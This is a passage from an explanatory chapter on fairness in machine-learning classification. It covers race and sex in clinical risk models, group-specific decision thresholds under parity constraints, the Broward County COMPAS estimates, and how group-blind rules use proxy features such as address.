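Adding group attributes can make a model less accurate for some of the patients who provide them. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a logistic regression to screen for sleep apnoea, with and without age and sex. Including these attributes reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. Women under 30 benefited most, as their error fell from 38.1% to 26.8%. But the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

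Both the shortage of data and the form of the model contributed to this. The model made one adjustment for age and one for sex, so it couldn't represent an effect of age that differed between men and women. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of 101 people in which young men and old women all have a condition, while young women and old men don't. A model without age or sex predicts that no one has the condition and makes 50 mistakes. A linear model with both makes only 24, but it wrongly predicts the condition for all 24 young women, whom the simpler model classified correctly.

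They then looked for this problem in six clinical datasets. In four of them, the usual method gave at least one group a significantly higher error. No alternative reliably avoided the problem. Training separate models removed all the violations in one dataset, but in another it raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30.

In another dataset, of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, adding race and sex to a model that predicted death in intensive care lowered the overall error by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for black men and by 1.9 for men who were neither black nor white. One remedy is to use the model that ignores race and sex for those two groups. For black men, however, a model trained only on their own records had an error 15.6 points lower than the group-blind model's. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 400 patients across six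 groups. They suggest that a group-aware model is sometimes harmful because it is badly designed, and that the group may still be informative.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that a clinical model should include race only where there is evidence that it helps. Checking for that evidence requires collecting data on race, even if the final model leaves race out. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) addresses the harder problem of avoiding harm to any group when nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to.

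### Race in diabetes screening

A more accurate model is useful only if it leads to better decisions. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) measured both accuracy and the quality of decisions, using health survey data on about 18,000 American adults. They compared a model that predicts diabetes from age and body mass index with one that also uses race and ethnicity. Guidelines imply that screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above about 1.5%.

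The group-blind model's risk estimates were badly wrong for some groups. About 2% of Asian patients assigned a 1% risk had diabetes, while just under 1.5% of white patients assigned a 2% risk did. Adding race and ethnicity to the model largely removed the discrepancy, but adding many other features, including family history, income and waist size, did not.

Yet most people got the same recommendation from both models:

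| | Same recommendation | Average gain per person, if screening costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |
| Everyone | not reported | $1.50 |

To calculate the gains, Coots and colleagues assumed that detecting a case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of a screening, so screening breaks even at a risk of 1/70, or about 1.4%. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient whose risk is 1.9% according to a race-blind model but really 1.3%. On these assumptions, screening that patient costs $100 and has an expected benefit of 70 × 1.3% × $100 = $91, so the mistake costs $9. As in the formula for the cost of blindness, a patient whose true risk is close to the break-even point loses little from a wrong recommendation.

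The averages are small partly because they include everyone whose recommendation stayed the same. Among the 16% of Asian patients whose recommendation changed, the average gain was about $48, nearly half the cost of a screening. Coots and colleagues say that using race could encourage the belief that racial differences are biological and could reduce patients' trust. They think such concerns could outweigh the clinical benefit.

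*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025) found the same pattern for other diseases. It started with established models that use race and averaged each patient's predicted risks over the racial groups, weighting each group by its share of people with the same other features. This is how η(x) is calculated above. The method assumes the race-aware predictions are correct, so it can't test them.

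| Disease and decision | Same recommendation | Net benefit of the race-blind model, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease, statins | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer, preventive drugs | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer, CT screening | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

One unit of benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has the disease or will develop it, before subtracting the cost. For cardiovascular disease, using race increases the benefit of the race-blind model by about half a per cent.

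The gains are much larger when treatment is scarce. Guidelines recommend statins from a risk of 7.5%, where the benefits just outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose there were only enough statins for people with a risk above 12%, about a quarter of the population. Patients close to this new threshold would have much to gain from treatment, so misjudging their risk would do more harm. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then add about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 black patients, on top of 533 from the race-blind model.

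Rationing by risk would also shift treatment towards black patients, whose cardiovascular risk the race-blind model underestimates. In the hiring case, the more accurate rule took jobs away from the group whose class prior was lower, but here it gives more treatment to a group whose prior is higher. The statistics are the same in both cases, but applicants are refused because they are unlikely to qualify and patients are treated because they are at high risk.

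### Medical practice in 2026

*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) measures how much accuracy race adds to models of lung function as more features are included. In British data, adding race to a model that included height reduced the average error for black people by 47.4%. Once the model also included sitting height, waist circumference and immigration status, adding race reduced the error by only 24.8%. In American data, the reduction fell from 29.5% to 10.7%, though it was as low as 0.9% before immigration status was included. For white people, adding race made little difference in either dataset, whichever features were included. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that race added nothing to a model of reoffending, so the value of knowing the group has to be measured case by case.

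Medical societies have mostly moved away from using race. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 societies had removed race from standard equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and the chances of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept it in calculators for the risks of chest surgery and of fractures from osteoporosis, because they judged that removing it would reduce accuracy too much and that the loss would fall unfairly on underserved patients.

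Lung function also shows why accuracy can be the wrong test. Doctors compare a patient's breathing with what the equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. An equation that uses race predicts black patients' measurements more closely. But if their lower average comes partly from pollution or dangerous work, the equation counts the damage as normal, and doctors may miss disease. A shared equation without race still has to set a normal level. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that the level in the new one is equivalent to assuming that 62% of the gap between black and white Americans came from such exposures.

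## What is the most accurate rule when groups must be selected at similar rates?

The most accurate way for an employer to equalise hiring rates is to rank the applicants within each group by class probability and go further down one group's list than the other's. This sets a separate probability threshold for each group, whereas the unconstrained rule uses the same threshold for everybody.

### The 2017 theorem

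Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved this for rules that maximise immediate utility, in which each person selected adds η − c. Their theorem covers four cases:

| Requirement | Most useful rule |
|---|---|
| None | Yes when η ≥ c, for everyone |
| Statistical parity: equal selection rates | One threshold per group |
| Predictive equality: equal false positive rates | One threshold per group, with different values |
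| Conditional statistical parity: equal selection rates among people who match on chosen "legitimate" factors | One threshold for each combination of group and factors |

A group's false positive rate is the share of its members with a negative outcome who get a yes anyway.

To prove the result for statistical parity, suppose the employer must hire 30% of each group. If the employer hires someone and passes over a person from the same group with a higher class probability, swapping the two raises utility without changing the hiring rate. So the best rule hires the 30% of each group with the highest class probabilities. As the common rate increases, the additional people hired are less and less likely to be qualified, so utility rises to a single peak and then falls. The best common rate is at that peak. There, hiring slightly more of both groups doesn't change utility, so the average of the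 thresholds, weighted by group size, equals c.

Equal false positive rates need a different argument, because a one-for-one swap changes the false positive rate. In pretrial detention, a false positive is a detained person who would not have committed a violent crime. Suppose a court detains four people with a 10% risk and releases nine people from the same group with a 60% risk. If it instead releases the four and detains the nine, it removes 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 expected false positives and adds 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, so the rate stays the same. The court detains five more people and prevents five more expected crimes, a gain of 5(1 − c). Any rule that isn't a threshold rule allows an exchange like this.

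The theorem assumes that class probabilities have a positive density between 0 and 1. This means that no fraction of the group is concentrated at a single probability, so some threshold selects exactly the share of the group that the employer wants. It also means that every range of probabilities contains some people, so only one threshold selects that share. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider this a weak assumption because a tiny amount of smoothing makes any distribution satisfy it.

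But when data have only a few yes-or-no features, many people share the same score, and the density assumption fails. In the earlier example of a training course, two-thirds of group a and one-sixth of group b have taken the course, and 70% of trained and 10% of untrained people would do the job well. No pair of thresholds gives equal hiring rates unless the employer hires everybody or nobody. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) drops the density assumption and proves that group thresholds are still optimal if the rule may choose at random among people exactly at the threshold. Here, the employer would hire every trained applicant from group b and a randomly chosen quarter of those from group a. The other three-quarters would be rejected, although they are as likely to do the job well as the trained applicants hired from group b.

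### Allowing some gap

In practice, the requirement is more often a maximum gap or a minimum ratio between selection rates than exact parity. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* extends the theorem to both the gap (Calders-Verwer) and the ratio (the p-% rule).

The 2017 result is about utility, of which accuracy is the special case with c = 1/2. With Y for the outcome, d for the decision and E for an average over everyone:

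accuracy = E[Yd + (1 − Y)(1 − d)] = E[2Yd − d] + 1 − E[Y] = 2u(d, 1/2) + 1 − E[Y]

In the hiring case, 35% of applicants are qualified, so accuracy is 65% plus twice the utility. An employer who hires nobody has a utility of zero and is right 65% of the time.

The rest of the proof reuses the swapping argument. If the best permitted rule selects a share q_a of group a and q_b of group b, it must be the most accurate rule with those two selection rates. That rule selects the people in each group who are most likely to have a positive outcome, so it applies a threshold to each group. This holds whether the constraint limits the gap between the selection rates or their ratio, though the best pair of rates generally differs between the two. Menon and Williamson independently derived optimal rules under similar constraints.

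Lipton and colleagues also show how to find the thresholds from a list of estimated class probabilities. If r = p/100, the p-% rule requires r·q_a − q_b ≤ 0.

1. Start with the most accurate decisions, using a threshold of 1/2 for everyone.
2. Consider every yes in group a and every no in group b. Reversing any of these decisions narrows the shortfall.
3. Score each possible reversal by how much it narrows the shortfall per expected mistake. For group a the score is r/[n_a(2η − 1)], and for group b it is 1/[n_b(1 − 2η)], where n_a and n_b are the sizes of the groups.
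4. Reverse the decisions in order, highest score first, and stop once the rates satisfy the rule.

For example, under an 80% rule with 100 applicants from each group, turning away someone from group a with η = 0.55 narrows the shortfall by 0.008 and adds 0.1 expected mistakes, for a score of 0.08. Hiring someone from group b with η = 0.40 narrows it by 0.01 and adds 0.2 expected mistakes, for a score of 0.05. The employer should therefore turn away the first person before hiring the second.

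A reversal doesn't change anyone else's score, so this greedy procedure never has to undo an earlier step, though with a finite list the last reversal may overshoot slightly. Within each group, it starts with the people closest to 1/2 and works outwards. If it stops at a score of s, it has reversed every yes in group a below 1/2 + r/(2n_a·s) and every no in group b above 1/2 − 1/(2n_b·s). This leaves one threshold per group.

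The theorem still holds if the employer must also select everyone in the disadvantaged group, group b, whom it would have selected without the constraint. If the only other constraint is a limit on the gap in selection rates, this "do no harm" condition doesn't reduce accuracy, because group b's threshold never rises above 1/2. It could reduce accuracy if the employer also had fewer jobs to offer.

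### The formula for the thresholds

Zeng and colleagues worked out the thresholds explicitly in 2022. For a limit on the Calders-Verwer gap, the most accurate rule says yes when

- η > 1/2 + t/(2p_a) in group a
- η > 1/2 − t/(2p_b) in group b

where p_a and p_b are the groups' shares of the population. The greedy procedure gives the same formula if r = 1 and t = 1/(ns), where n is the total number of applicants. The number t is zero if the unconstrained rule already satisfies the limit. Otherwise it is the smallest value that brings the gap down to the permitted size.

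Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the formula from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests. The lemma shows how to detect as many true effects as possible while keeping false alarms to a fixed rate. The fairness problem has the same structure. Each yes brings a benefit of 2η − 1 in accuracy. It also widens the gap in proportion to 1/p_a if the person is from group a, or narrows it in proportion to 1/p_b if the person is from group b. The best rule says yes whenever the benefit exceeds t times the effect on the gap, and rearranging this gives the two thresholds. (The 2024 paper's summary of the formula leaves out the 2 in front of p_a and p_b, but its general theorem is right.)

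When the limit is binding, narrowing the gap by one more percentage point lowers accuracy by about t percentage points. After estimating the class probabilities in the ordinary way, one can quickly find t by repeatedly halving the search range, because a higher t never increases q_a − q_b.

In the hiring case, the groups are the same size, so the thresholds are simply 1/2 + t and 1/2 − t:

| Calders-Verwer gap | Threshold, a | Threshold, b | Cut-off, a | Cut-off, b | Hired, a | Hired, b | Accuracy |
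|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 points (no limit) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 56.9 | 50% | 16% | 86.5% |
| 19.6 points | 0.67 | 0.33 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 42% | 22% | 85.2% |
| 10 points | 0.75 | 0.25 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 36% | 26% | 83.2% |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 57.7 | 49.2 | 31% | 31% | 80.3% |

Group b needs the higher score when the gap in hiring rates is not limited, but group a needs it when the rates must be equal. Of the two applicants who both scored 53, the employer now hires the one from group b and rejects the one from group a. When the gap is 19.6 points, both groups have the same cut-off score of 53.5, even though their probability thresholds are 2/3 and 1/3.

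Requiring equal hiring rates lowers accuracy by 6.2 points here. Compared with the unconstrained rule, the employer rejects about 185 more applicants out of every 1,000 from group a, including 125 who are qualified. It also hires about 154 more out of every 1,000 from group b, including 48 who are qualified.

Accuracy falls faster as the gap narrows. Reducing the gap from 34 points to 19.6 lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, while reducing it from 10 to zero lowers accuracy by 2.9. The employer starts by reversing decisions that were nearly coin tosses and ends by rejecting people from group a who are more than 80% likely to be qualified. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for any measure of disparity that is a weighted sum of the decisions, each further reduction lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size.

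The same pattern appears in real data. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, predicted who earns more than $50,000 in the Adult dataset, a collection of American census records. Tightening the permitted gap from 14 points to 12 lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 80.7%, while tightening it from 2 points to zero lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 79.1%. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points between the 14-point gap and zero, so not every problem involves a loss as large as the one in the hiring case.

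### Group size and the choice of measure

The smaller group's threshold moves further because the formula divides by each group's share. Changing ten hiring decisions shifts a small group's selection rate more than a large group's, so making most of the adjustment in the small group reduces overall accuracy less.

Suppose group b makes up only 10% of applicants. Equalizing hiring rates raises group a's cut-off by 1 point, to 51.0, and lowers group b's by more than 13, to 43.6. The employer then hires about 48% of each group, including anyone from group b with at least a 7% chance of being qualified. The error rate barely changes in group a but rises from 11% to 30% in group b. Average accuracy falls by only 2 points, so it doesn't reflect how poor the decisions about group b have become. If unqualified hires soon lose their jobs, equal hiring rates may not help group b.

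The p-% rule leads to different thresholds. In the greedy scores, r multiplies only group a's term, so with equal-sized groups and an 80% rule, group a's threshold moves 80% as far as group b's. In the original hiring case, the thresholds are 0.74 for group a and 0.20 for group b, and the corresponding cut-offs are 55.3 and 49.9. The employer hires 37% of group a and 30% of group b, with 82.4% accuracy. The 80% rule avoids about a third of the accuracy loss that exact parity would cause.

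Requiring equal false positive rates reduces accuracy much less in this case. The test works identically in both groups, so any single cut-off on the score gives them the same false positive rate. The most accurate cut-off is 53.1, which a group-blind employer would also choose, and accuracy falls only to 85.2%. This cut-off corresponds to probability thresholds of 0.65 and 0.32 in the two groups, which match the separate formula that Zeng and colleagues give for equal false positive rates. The theorem's "group-specific thresholds" are thresholds on probability, and here an employer could apply them through the single score cut-off, without knowing anyone's group.

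### What parity would cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated these losses for 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had compiled the data to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The outcome was an arrest for a violent crime within two years.

COMPAS scores are coarse, so the researchers trained their own model on all the available features except race, including age, sex and criminal history. It ranked defendants by risk slightly better than COMPAS did (0.75 against 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They assumed that judges would detain 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS classified as medium or high risk. For each requirement, they looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

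| Requirement | Detainees whom the unconstrained rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates for the same number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

When the number of detainees is fixed, detaining a lower-risk person means releasing a higher-risk one. Equal detention rates would therefore replace 170 of every 1,000 detainees with lower-risk people. The 9% is a relative increase in crimes by released defendants, not an extra 9 crimes per 100 people.

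The unconstrained rule also had large disparities. With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

Both sets of figures depend on choices that can't be made from the data alone. In the third row, only prior convictions, grouped into four bands, count as a legitimate reason for different detention rates. If every feature counted, the requirement would impose no constraint. The outcome also records arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same offence, the model underestimates white defendants' risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this is less of a problem for violent crime than for minor offences.

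### Why one threshold gives unequal rates

The disparities in Broward County arise because a larger share of black defendants had high estimated risks. Selection rates and error rates depend not only on where the threshold is set but also on how many people are far above or below it.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, and they encountered it when trying to detect discrimination by comparing outcomes. Under the unconstrained rule, the employer uses a threshold of 1/2 for both groups, so the last person hired from each has a 50% chance of being qualified. Of those hired, 84% from group a and 77% from group b are qualified, because group a has more people far above the threshold. An auditor who compared these averages might wrongly conclude that the employer set a lower standard for group b. To detect a double standard, the auditor would have to compare the people in each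 group who were only just hired.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that fairness measures based on detention rates or false positive rates have the same weakness. Researchers have to infer human judges' thresholds from such averages, but they can inspect an algorithm's thresholds directly. Whether a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard is also disputed, because it depends partly on how good the risk estimates are for each group.

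Selection rates can differ even if the groups have the same base rate. Suppose everyone in one group has a 20% risk of offending, while half of another group has a 5% risk and half has a 35% risk. The average is 20% in both. A court that detains people above a 30% threshold would detain nobody from the first group and half of the second. Of the people in the second group who would not have offended, it would detain about 41%. So equalising base rates would not necessarily remove the conflict between accuracy and parity.

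### Predictive parity can favour weaker candidates

Under equal selection rates or equal false positive rates, the most accurate rule never passes over someone for a member of the same group who is less likely to succeed. Conditional statistical parity guarantees this only among members of a group who match on the legitimate factors, since people with different factors can face different thresholds. Predictive parity, which requires the people selected from each group to succeed at the same rate, does not guarantee this even among people who match. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) shows that the most accurate rule under this requirement may reject the people in one group who are most likely to succeed.

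Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority:

| Class probability | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 360 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 450 | 0 |

The unconstrained employer hires 450 people from the majority, of whom 76% are qualified. But 90% of the whole minority is qualified, so under any threshold that hires from the minority, at least 90% of those hired are qualified. To reach 90% in the majority, the employer would have to cut majority hiring to 135, turning away 315 people who are each 70% likely to be qualified. This adds 126 expected mistakes.

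The employer can satisfy the rule more accurately by keeping all 450 majority hires and lowering the success rate among minority hires to 76%, the same as the majority's. To do this, it hires the 20 doubtful minority candidates and only about 22 of the 80 certain ones. This adds only 58 mistakes, all of them rejections of minority candidates who are sure to be good at the job.

The Neyman-Pearson argument doesn't apply to predictive parity, because predictive parity is measured by a ratio whose denominator, the number of people selected, changes with the rule. Zeng and colleagues prove that group thresholds remain optimal if, under the unconstrained rule, the selected members of every group succeed at a rate at least as high as the highest base rate of any group. This is true in the hiring case, where the lowest success rate is 77% and the highest base rate is 50%. It is also true whenever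 no group's base rate exceeds c, which is likely when wrongly selecting someone does great harm. Their algorithm checks this condition first and recommends a different fairness measure if the condition fails.

### Several groups and several requirements

Employers have to consider more than one characteristic. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, distinguish limits on differences in selection rates for each characteristic separately from limits across every combination of characteristics. Suppose an employer hires 60% of white men and black women but 40% of black men and white women, and all four groups are equally large. The employer then hires 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, even though the rates differ among the four combinations.

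When the rule may use the characteristics, Yang and colleagues find that the optimal rule has one constant threshold for each combination of them, whether the limit is on the difference or the ratio between selection rates. If the employer limits gaps by race and by sex separately, each person's threshold is c plus one adjustment for race and another for sex. If the employer limits gaps across every combination, each subgroup can have its own adjustment, which gives more protection but requires good probability estimates for some very small groups.

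An employer might also want to satisfy several fairness measures at once. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) require equal selection rates, equal true and false positive rates, and predictive parity, each within a tolerance. They calculate which pairs of true and false positive rates an existing classifier can reach in each group, choose the most accurate combination within those limits, and achieve it by randomly mixing threshold rules. On COMPAS and census income data, the method approximately met all three requirements, with an accuracy loss close to the theoretical minimum. Because of the randomness, two people in the same group with the same features can get different decisions.

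### Estimating the trade-off from data

With limited records, the employer has to estimate the thresholds as well as the class probabilities, and Zeng and colleagues show that this can add to the error. They prove a lower bound on any method's worst-case excess error, using a measure that also penalises rules for exceeding the permitted gap. The bound depends on whichever is harder to estimate, the probabilities or the thresholds. If the unconstrained rule comfortably satisfies the limit, the thresholds stay at 1/2 and only the probabilities have to be estimated.

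*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* estimates the whole curve of minimum error against the gap between groups, which can help someone choose a limit on the gap. It needs only class probabilities and group labels, not the underlying features. It tries successive values of t, applies the threshold formula, and calculates the resulting gap and error. In tests on simulated data, images labelled by several people, and the Adult dataset, the estimated minimum error was lower than the error of three existing fairness methods. A fourth method gave an even lower curve for selection rates, but it calculates a different bound, which classifiers may not be able to reach. The Adult probabilities came from a logistic regression, so that curve shows the lowest error possible with the regression's estimates, and a better model might achieve a lower one.

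The formula also makes the limit easy to change later. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) expresses the thresholds as log-odds, the scale many classifiers use for their raw scores. In the hiring case, equal selection rates require log-odds of at least 1.54 in group a and −1.54 in group b. An employer who later allows a 10-point gap can change these thresholds to 1.12 and −1.12 without retraining the model.

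## What changes if the group may be used in training but not in decisions?

An employer who may study group membership in past records, but may not use it when deciding, can equalise hiring rates only through applicants' other features. If those features carry no information about group beyond what they carry about qualification, equalising the rates means giving up all the accuracy gained from the test. If they carry more, the most accurate rule with equal rates uses them to guess each applicant's group.

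### Three ways to train a blind rule

Disparate learning processes (DLPs) use group membership in training but output a group-blind rule. They were designed this way because using a protected characteristic directly in a decision may be unlawful, and sometimes nobody knows an applicant's group at that point. Leaving the group out of the data altogether does not equalise selection rates, as the single cut-off of 50 showed. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* compares DLPs to designing a fair test in advance, where the designers may check how each group does on a draft but everyone then sits the same final version.

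The methods take three main forms:

- **A constraint.** The algorithm looks for the most accurate rule among those that keep some measure of disparity below a limit. The covariance method of Zafar and colleagues works this way.
- **A regulariser.** The algorithm minimises errors plus a penalty for disparity, and the user chooses how heavily the penalty counts.
- **Altered training data.** The designer changes the records first and then trains in the ordinary way. One early method turned some recorded rejections in the protected group into acceptances.

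The first two forms are hard to optimize directly because a selection rate changes only when somebody crosses the decision boundary. A small change in the rule usually leaves the rate the same, which gives the algorithm no information about which way to adjust the rule. Researchers therefore replace the rate with a smooth substitute. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson warn that a good score on the substitute does not guarantee a small disparity.

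Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, worked out when a smooth objective can safely replace the real one. Their test uses the slopes of the two smooth functions, one for errors and one for disparity, at the decision boundary. Checking each function separately isn't enough, because the result also depends on how they combine. If the pair passes, a model that comes close to the best value of the smooth objective also comes close to the best value of the real one. This guarantee assumes that the model can take any form, so a linear classifier may still fall short.

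Constraints and regularisers also change what the model's output means. An ordinary model that gives an applicant 0.6 is estimating a 60% chance that the person is qualified. Lipton and colleagues point out that after training with a fairness penalty, it is unclear what the number estimates.

Altering the data can fail in a simpler way. Suppose the employer reweights the hiring records so that 35% of each group is qualified. In the altered records, group membership is unrelated to both scores and outcomes, so every group-blind rule selects the same share of each group. The best such rule for those records is a cut-off score of 53.1. Among the real applicants, whose scores still depend on their group, that cut-off hires 42.5% of group a and 22.7% of group b. Zeng and colleagues point out that, in general, a rule trained on balanced data can be unbalanced in use if the features still depend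 on the group.

They also show which change to the training records does work when the rule may use the group as an input. To equalize hiring rates in the hiring example, the employer should weight each qualified member of group a by 0.18 and each unqualified member by 0.82, and swap these weights in group b. Ordinary training on the weighted records then gives the cut-offs of 57.7 and 49.2 derived earlier.

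### Why a DLP cannot beat group thresholds

Theorem 4 of the 2018 paper compares a DLP with the best group-aware rule that has the same selection rates. The group-aware rule can't do worse, because group-aware rules include those that ignore the group. The theorem also shows that it is strictly better unless the two rules make the same decisions.

Suppose the DLP hires a share q_a of group a and q_b of group b. The proof takes one group at a time.

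1. In group a, let t_a be the class probability that exactly a share q_a of the group exceeds. The threshold rule hires the people above t_a.
2. Some members of group a get a job only under the threshold rule, and others only under the DLP. These two sets are the same size, because both rules hire the same share of the group.
3. Everybody in the first set has a class probability of at least t_a, and everybody in the second has at most t_a. Replacing the second set with the first therefore never reduces the expected number of qualified people hired.
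4. The same argument holds in group b with its own threshold, t_b. Adding the two groups, weighted by size, gives the result.

The argument also gives the size of the loss:

accuracy lost by the DLP = 2 × the average of |η(x,z) − t_z| over all applicants, counting zero wherever the two rules agree

The printed proof pools everyone whom only the threshold rule selects, without dividing them by group. Its argument is that they have higher class probabilities because that rule selects the highest ones. This is true within a group but not across groups. At equal hiring rates, the threshold rule hires someone from group b with a 20% chance of being qualified and rejects someone from group a with an 80% chance. The theorem is still correct, but its proof needs to compare people within each group.

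The proof holds the selection rates fixed at those the DLP produced. If a different pair of rates would also satisfy the limit on disparity with fewer mistakes, the best group-aware rule can use that pair and gain more accuracy.

### The hiring case without the group

With only one test score, the theorem's inequality can become an equality. The score already ranks people correctly within each group, so no group-aware rule with the same two hiring rates is more accurate than a single cut-off of 53.1. The blind employer is limited instead by how few pairs of hiring rates it can achieve.

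Write TPR for the share of qualified applicants a rule hires (the true positive rate) and FPR for its false positive rate. The test works identically in both groups, so any rule based on the score alone has the same TPR and FPR in each. A group's hiring rate is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, and subtracting one group's from the other's gives:

gap = (0.5 − 0.2) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.3 × (TPR − FPR)

The gap is zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means hiring qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. The rule is then no better than a lottery. If it hires a share r of everyone, its accuracy is 0.35r + 0.65(1 − r) = 65% − 30% × r, which is highest when r is zero. **The most accurate blind rule with equal hiring rates refuses everybody and is right 65% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the group-aware rule.**

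An employer with jobs to fill would have an accuracy below 65%. Under the group-aware rule, the employer hires about 31% of each group, and 74% of those hired are qualified. If the employer hired the same number by lottery, 35% of those hired would be qualified and the accuracy would be 56%.

Looser limits are also expensive, and they push the blind employer in opposite directions:

| Limit | Best blind cut-off | Hired, a | Hired, b | Blind accuracy | Group-aware accuracy |
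|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 42.5% | 22.7% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| Gap of at most 10 points | 64.1 | 17% | 7% | 76.4% | 83.2% |
| Ratio of at least 80% | 40.3 | 73% | 59% | 67.4% | 82.4% |
| Equal rates | nobody hired | 0% | 0% | 65.0% | 80.3% |

The blind employer shrinks the gap in hiring rates by raising the cut-off until few people from either group get in. That lowers the ratio of the two rates, because nearly everyone hired at a very high cut-off is qualified, so the ratio approaches 20%/50%, or 40%. To satisfy an 80% rule, the employer has to lower the cut-off until almost half of the unqualified applicants get in.

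### Features that reveal the group

DLPs are meant for richer data than a single score. Lipton and colleagues note that the approach assumes the features carry information about the group, since otherwise only a trivial rule, such as accepting or refusing everyone, achieves parity. They distinguish features that fully encode the group from those that partly encode it.

Suppose the employer also knows whether each applicant lives east or west of a river. Within each group, address is unrelated to qualification or test scores. If everyone in group b lives in the east and everyone in group a lives in the west, address identifies the group. The employer can then require a test score of 49.2 from people in the east and 57.7 from people in the west. This rule doesn't use the group directly, but it makes the same decisions as the best group-aware rule.

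If a function g recovers the group from the features, so that z = g(x), then any group-aware rule f(x,z) can be rewritten as f(x,g(x)), which takes only x. The rewritten rule formally has treatment parity, but Lipton and colleagues think it should be no less legally suspect than the original. The DLP has to be flexible enough to compute g. For example, a linear classifier using two yes-or-no features could not pick out the members of group b if they were the people with exactly one of those features.

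Partial encoding is much more common. Suppose 80% of group b lives in the east and 80% of group a in the west. The most accurate blind rule with equal hiring rates sets a threshold of 47.9 for people in the east and 61.1 for people in the west. It hires 30% of each group with an accuracy of 78.2%. Separate thresholds for each group would reach 80.3% accuracy at the same hiring rates.

Suppose two members of group b apply. One lives in the west and scores 60, which gives a 65% chance of being qualified. The other lives in the east and scores 48, which gives a 14% chance. The blind rule favours group b by using address as a proxy for membership, so it refuses the first applicant and hires the second. Group thresholds would never do this, because they preserve the ordering within each group.

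The rule can also leave some members of group b worse off than they would be with no limit on disparity. Without that limit, the best blind cut-offs are 55.2 in the east and 51.2 in the west. Equal hiring rates give jobs to about 129 more of every 1,000 people in group b, all in the east, but about 32 in the west lose jobs they would otherwise have had. Members of group a who live in the east also face a lower cut-off than before.

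The strength of the encoding makes a large difference:

| Share of b in the east and of a in the west | Cut-off, east | Cut-off, west | Hired from each group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nobody hired | nobody hired | 0% | 65.0% |
| 60% | 46.4 | nobody hired | 23% | 70.7% |
| 80% | 47.9 | 61.1 | 30% | 78.2% |
| 90% | 48.6 | 58.9 | 31% | 79.5% |
| 100% | 49.2 | 57.7 | 31% | 80.3% |

A weak clue to group membership leads to harsher treatment than a strong one. When address barely distinguishes the groups, the employer has to give it a lot of weight to equalise the hiring rates, and at 60% the best rule rejects everyone in the west, whatever their score.

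In the table, collecting addresses can raise the blind employer's accuracy from 65% to 78% or more, even though address adds nothing to a prediction of job performance once the group is known. As Lipton and colleagues describe, a DLP therefore gives practitioners an incentive to add features that predict the protected characteristic, even if they are irrelevant to the job.

### The best group-blind rule

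Menon and Williamson had already found the general form of these rules in 2017. The share of group a that a blind rule selects is the average of d(x)P(a|x) over all applicants, divided by the group's share of the population, p_a. The same holds for group b. Selecting a person with features x therefore changes the gap in proportion to

w(x) = P(a|x)/p_a − P(b|x)/p_b

which is positive for people whose features make group a more likely than its share of the population would suggest. The argument that gave the group thresholds then carries over, and the best rule says yes when

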